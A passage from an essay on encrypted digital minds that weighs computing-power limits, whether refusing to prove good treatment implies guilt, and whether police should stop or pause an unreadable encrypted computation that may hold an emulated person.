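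The limit would be much less effective against TEEs, because they add so little computing overhead. One megawatt runs about 500 B200 chips at 2 kilowatts each. They have nearly enough memory for a middle-case emulation and could run it at about a twentieth of normal speed, giving the victim 18 days of experience a year. A limit low enough to prevent that would also affect many hospitals and companies that use confidential AI services.

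The limit would also affect the people whom encryption is supposed to protect. To live at normal speed, a lawful emulation with all her synapses would need more power than the limit allows. She would have to slow down or become readable. An exception for machines that only a licensed inspector can read would stop her host from reading her, but it would bring back the problems of the key share.

### Whether refusing to prove innocence is evidence of guilt

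If a tenant could prove that a server held no prohibited mind, an inspector might reasonably ask why anyone innocent would refuse. One reply to a forum thought experiment about encrypted civilisations extends this reasoning. The civilisation with the best conditions gains by proving how good they are. Outsiders then think worse of those still hidden, so the next best also proves its conditions, and eventually only the worst have any reason to stay hidden.

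The same reasoning applies to five data centres. Suppose an inspector would score their treatment of digital minds at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 if she could see inside. She can't, so she assumes each deserves the average, 50. The centres with 90 and 70 prove their scores because they deserve better than 50. The average of the other three is 30, so the centre with 50 proves its score too. The average of the last two is 20, so the centre with 30 does the same. Only the centre with 10 stays silent, which lets the inspector infer its score.

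The result changes if proofs are expensive. Suppose a proof costs a centre as much money as 25 points of reputation are worth to it. The centre with 90 still gains by proving its score, since it would otherwise count as 50. The average of the rest is then 40, so the centre with 70 also proves its score. But the centre with 50 would gain only 20 points over the new average of 30, which is worth less than the proof costs. It and the two worst centres stay silent, and the inspector can't tell the three apart. The expensive case is the realistic one, because cryptographic proofs still take far more computing than the work they cover and no one has written a reliable test for a prohibited mind.

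How strongly a refusal suggests guilt also depends on how often innocent people refuse. When guilt is rare, most refusals can come from innocent people, just as most of an inspection program's alarms can be false. If one tenant in 10,000 is guilty, a refusal means at least even odds of guilt only if no more than about one innocent tenant in 10,000 refuses. Refusals by lawyers, doctors and political exiles alone would probably exceed that rate.

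The argument also assumes that the tenant and the inspector agree on what good treatment is, since otherwise a proof of it would not help the tenant. A community of emulations that keeps a demanding religious fast might consider its members' lives excellent but expect an outsider to see cruelty. It might also fear an inspector who wants to abolish emulation. Such a community could use secrecy to protect itself from inspectors, even though they would treat the secrecy as an admission of guilt.

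The most serious weakness is the assumption that the minds inside chose to be hidden. When a copy is stolen, the thief, not the victim, chooses the encryption. A court that destroys every computation whose owner won't open it to inspection would kill the victim because the thief refused. A presumption of guilt could justify fining the tenant or granting a search warrant, but it gives no reason to harm whoever is in the machine.

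### Whether to stop a computation that nobody can read

Suppose the police find a server running FHE whose tenant has died and whose key no longer exists. They have to decide whether to leave it running, but they can't find out whether it holds a happy person, a tortured one or ordinary software.

One reason to stop the server is that, if jessicata is right that an encrypted mind is probably conscious, it could be torturing someone whom no one will ever be able to check on. Many people would rather have a future version of themselves ended than tortured without limit, even if that future self had come to want the torture. The server also wastes electricity. By the earlier estimates, the electricity needed to run an encrypted mind for one second, with the synapse strengths hidden, could run an unencrypted person for about 360,000 seconds, or four days. If only the total amount of happiness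 matters, the authorities should switch off the server and use the power for people whose happiness they can check.

Someone who thinks killing is wrong can answer the point about waste by saying that a person who already exists has a claim to go on living, which the authorities can't cancel by creating happier people. We don't close expensive hospital wards to free up money to support more healthy babies.

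The worry about torture is harder to dismiss, but a rule that lets ignorance alone justify ending a life would permit too much. Suppose our universe lay inside a larger one, whose inhabitants couldn't see whether our lives were good. The rule would let them destroy us as a precaution, though most of us would want them to have some evidence first.

A destroyed key isn't good evidence of cruelty either. *Cryptographic Life* imagines customers who send encrypted programs to hosts hundreds of light years away. Remote attestation would be hopeless at that distance, because the reply to a challenge would take centuries. A traveller who distrusted her host might well choose FHE, and might prefer that no key existed for anyone to steal. If the tenant had paid for ten more years of electricity, it would show that somebody wanted the computation to continue, but that person could be a torturer.

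A third possibility is for the host to add a guardian program to the circuit, which would examine the hidden data and improve the conditions of anyone it found. The guardian would work with the real values inside the encryption, though the host would still see only ciphertext. Livengood, a commenter on LessWrong, doubts that a host can always obtain the public key needed to encrypt new values. In schemes like those described earlier, lacking that key shouldn't prevent the attempt, because the host can insert an ordinary number as an unprotected ciphertext.

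The guardian would face the same obstacles as a circuit that searched the hidden data for prohibited minds and erased them. It might not recognise the data's format, and nobody outside would find out if it crippled a contented person. It would also run as slowly as everything else on the server.

The safest first step for a server in police custody is to save the ciphertexts and pause the computation. The person inside wouldn't notice, any torture would stop, and the police could look for a copy of the key or wait for someone to break the encryption. Storing the ciphertexts of a whole brain would be expensive, but far cheaper than running the brain. The pause would have to end eventually, because never restarting the file is the same choice as switching the server off on the first day.
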